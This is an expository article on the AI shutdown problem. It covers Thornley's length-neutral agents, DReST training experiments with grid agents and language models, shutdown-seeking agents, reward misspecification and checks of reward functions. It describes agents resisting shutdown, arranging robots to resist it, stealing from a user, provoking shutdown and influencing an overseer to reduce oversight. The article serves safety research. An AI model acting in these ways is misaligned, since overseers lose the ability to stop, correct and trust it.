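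Thornley argues that an agent like this wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In the real world, each of a competent agent's options leaves some chance of every length of time before shutdown, so resisting only changes the probabilities. An agent with no preference between two outcomes has no reason to give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as a customer who likes all the flavours equally has no reason to bribe the ice cream seller to fix a prize wheel.

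In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it uses up the first paperclip but raises its chance of survival to 90%.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if the run is short | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if the run is long | 3 | 2 |
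| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately at each length and allows shutdown because doing so is better at both lengths.

When one option is better at some run lengths and worse at others, Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, requires the agent to add up each option's expected utilities across the lengths. The agent then acts like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down. Unlike Armstrong's agents, it still treats shutdown as possible, and designers can choose how much weight it gives to short runs.

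Neutral agents can still block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of the off-button. They also have a reason to arrange for long runs to happen when their prospects are good. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown only if the agent's prospects turn out to be good. This raises the agent's average payoff in long runs from 2.5 to 3.3, so a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so takes few enough resources. Thornley expects such arrangements to take a lot of resources and to be easy for people to notice.

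### Rewarding variety

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training POST agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

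Here, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length.

Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. Dividing by m makes each coin worth 1 in the first round. If the agent presses the button and then takes the smaller coin, it earns only 0.5. With λ = 0.9, the best coin in the second round earns the agent 0.95 if it repeats the first round's length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't alternate on purpose because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to press the button half the time and always take the best coin available at the chosen length. Over 32 rounds,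 this policy earns about 32.7 on average, while choosing the same length every time earns 15.9.

The 2025 experiments used very simple agents, each trained in a single grid world. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks, training agents on 976 small grids and testing them on 200 new ones. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In the table, usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly.

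| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, so the grid agents still chose one length more often than the other. The DReST agents collected a larger share of the available coins than the ordinary agents on new grids, but a smaller share on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting partly at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

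These scores measure whether the agents learned what DReST rewards, not whether they would allow shutdown. In a more direct test, the language model could increase its expected score by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The model trained on the ordinary reward did so in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. But a model that had learned to answer at random would do so in about 50%.

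A later version of the experiment, which used two larger models, addresses this objection. It measured the average probability that the models would give something up to delay shutdown. DReST training cut this probability from 62% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, well below the 50% that random answers would give. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had learned something broader than neutrality.

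### Whether neutrality survives a ruin penalty

Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a crash doesn't shorten the run. A drone that is neutral about run length can therefore still prefer not to crash. If it crashes at step 1 and the signal comes at step 5, the run is as long as one in which it worked until step 5.

In Thornley's example, a litter-collecting robot is certain to receive the signal at step 5. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of earning 4 and a 50% chance of being wrecked and earning nothing. If it waits, it loses a step but earns 3 for certain. Crossing at once earns 2 on average, so a neutral robot waits.

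The training code has to follow the same definition. Most code ends the episode at a crash. If a designer applied DReST to such code and measured run length by the end of the episode, a crash at step 5 would count as a run of length 5. The crash penalty would then no longer deter the drone from crashing, because avoiding the crash would make the run longer and DReST trains the drone not to prefer longer runs. If crashing were the only way for a run to last five steps, DReST would even reward the drone for crashing occasionally to vary its run lengths. To prevent this, the designer has to keep counting steps after a crash, with the drone in an absorbing state, until the shutdown signal is due.

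Neutrality can also raise the penalty the drone needs. An ordinary drone stays on the high path once C exceeds about 102, because a crash also loses it 100 points of future reward. In a run that is about to end, there is almost no future reward to lose, so the penalty has to outweigh the extra 2 points by itself:

0.99 × 0.01 × C > 2,

which gives C > 202. A penalty above 202 makes the high path better at every length.

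This assumes that a crash doesn't change when the signal comes. Suppose the operator immediately switches off any drone that crashes. A risky flight has a 1% chance of crashing, and 1% of the flights that don't crash end early for unrelated reasons. About half of the short risky flights are then crashes, and none of the long ones are. If the drone always gives short runs a weight of 1%, it treats the risk of a crash as 0.5% instead of 1%, and the designer has to double the penalty to get the same caution.

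The threat of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent either. Thornley describes an agent that manages a user's money. It can earn $1 honestly and have a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2 and have a 1% chance of running that long. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft brings in $3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. That works for harms people can tolerate happening once. For a crash that could kill someone, the designer has to put the penalty in the objective from the start.

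### Making shutdown the goal

A designer could also make shutdown the only thing the agent wants, rather than something it is neutral about, and have it do useful work to earn it. The drone might get a reward of 0 for flying and 100 for being shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that designers could implement this with reinforcement learning and could also use such agents as trip wires. For example, they could put the off-button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable agent could get past. If the agent switched itself off, they would know it had that capability. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) also considers making shutdown an AI's primary goal and discusses when this would be wise.

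The familiar worry is that the agent will misbehave to get switched off. Suppose the drone's inspection takes 50 steps. Finishing it and then being shut down is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 61. Swooping at windows is worth 99 if it gets the drone shut down after one step, so the drone will swoop rather than finish the inspection.

The designer could give the 100 points only for a shutdown that follows a finished inspection. But an early shutdown would then be worth 0, and the drone could gain up to 61 points by resisting it. If every shutdown earned the points, the drone would instead have a reason to provoke one. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that designers can overcome this problem of manipulation. If the drone had its own off-button, it wouldn't need to provoke anyone, but it would also have no reason to work before pressing it. The designer also has to make sure that a crash doesn't count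 as a shutdown, or the drone will crash on purpose.

An agent meant to seek shutdown may even stay on if its reward function rewards a step towards shutdown as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this kind of error. It can happen when an algorithm learns rewards from people's choices, because people often choose something for what it leads to. In one experiment the paper cites, an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave it credit for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely.

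If shutdown is the goal, the learned reward may likewise give credit for approaching it. Suppose the drone gets 50 points for landing and shutting down, but the learned reward also gives it 1 point for every step it spends above the landing pad. Hovering there forever is worth 100, so the drone never lands.

Marklund and colleagues proved that even slight confusion can have this effect in a model with three states. The agent usually has to wait a long time before it can pass through a penalized intermediate state to a large reward M. If it can collect M only about once in 100 steps, it averages about M/100 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state M/20, the agent earns about five times as much by staying there. The theorem covers only this model, and the paper's discussion of shutdown is an informal illustration. The confusion would do the most harm in tasks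 where the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can freely repeat a step towards it.

### Making honest failure cheap

Some language models resist shutdown because they haven't finished a task, so the score for an unfinished task matters too. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so there was no evidence of how it would affect behaviour.

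If a company trains a model to follow such a rule, the rewards have to agree with it. Let success score B and honest failure F. Suppose the model can't finish the task honestly, and that cheating gets it B unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d and subtracts P. It does best to fail honestly if

F > (1 − d)B − dP.

With B = 10 and d = 20%, if honest failure scores 0, the penalty for cheating must be more than 40. If the designer treats honest failure as a kind of ruin and scores it −50, the penalty must be more than 290. If honest failure scores more than 8, cheating needs no penalty.

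A model can still have reason to attempt a task when the penalty for failure is small. If success scores 10, failure scores 8, and an honest attempt succeeds half the time, attempting the task is worth 9 on average, so the model tries as long as the effort subtracts less than 1 point. The small penalty also gives the model less reason to resist an operator who stops it halfway, provided the code scores an interrupted task no lower than an honest failure.

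### What the methods cost

Thorstad objects that some solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety, and applies this objection to POST agents. In one grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, but a POST agent presses it only about half the time, no matter how much the extra coins are worth.

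In the game with coins worth 2 and 4, the ordinary agent collects 4 per round and the neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 1,000, the ordinary agent would collect 1,000 and the neutral one would average 501. The loss can't exceed half of what is available when there are two possible run lengths, but it can when there are more. It could be even larger in real tasks, since a neutral agent won't give up even a small amount to extend a run. The usefulness scores don't reflect this loss, because they compare what an agent collected only with what it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

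Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley, writing earlier about similar cases, argues that ignoring such an effect is a mistake only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other. The tax dodger would rather be free than in jail, but a neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one.

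That argument defends the agent's consistency, but its users may still want the longer run. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful because they can invest. Given a choice between adding $1 to a user's account now and adding $3 one step later, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can choose the $3. It gives up control over how long it runs. The operator can make up some of the loss by extending runs that are going well, though the agent has little reason to ask for an extension.

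Thorstad argues more broadly that neutrality may not be worth its drawbacks if agents are unlikely to resist shutdown in the first place. Whether it is worthwhile will depend on the system. The drawbacks are small for a drone whose operator decides when each flight ends, but they could be serious for an agent that has to keep a service running through unexpected failures.

### Checking a reward function

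Before training starts, a designer can check an objective by listing every way a run can end, along with the value the code gives to each ending. The agent's gain from avoiding an ending is

value of continuing − coded value of the ending.

The table does this for a drone with a crash penalty of 200. The designer kept a default setting that applies the penalty to every ending except time limits, and added a bonus of 50 for finishing the inspection.

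| Ending | Coded value | Value of continuing | Gain from avoiding it | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | −200 | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Operator's stop | −200 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Inspection finished | −150 | 100 | 250 | 110 |
| Automatic landing with an empty battery | −200 | −197 | 3 | 0 |
| Time limit, with bootstrapping | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only the first and last rows are right. As written, the code rewards the drone as strongly for avoiding its operator's stop as for avoiding a crash, and gives it a reason never to finish the inspection. The error in the battery row is less obvious. If the drone ignores the automatic landing, it earns 1 point for one last step of flight and then crashes, for a total of 1 − 0.99 × 200 = −197. This is slightly better than the −200 it gets for landing safely.

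The designer should repeat the check for situations where continuing is worth less. In the bad weather, for example, a fixed credit of 100 would lead the drone to provoke a stop. If the code records the stop as a truncation and keeps bootstrapping, the credit follows the current value of continuing. The designer should also make sure the drone can't remove or switch off the receiver.

The designer needs to repeat the check whenever the rewards change. If they add 1 point per step of flight to encourage the drone to stay in the air, the high path becomes worth 200 points. Finishing the inspection still scores 110, so the drone gets 90 more points by leaving it unfinished.
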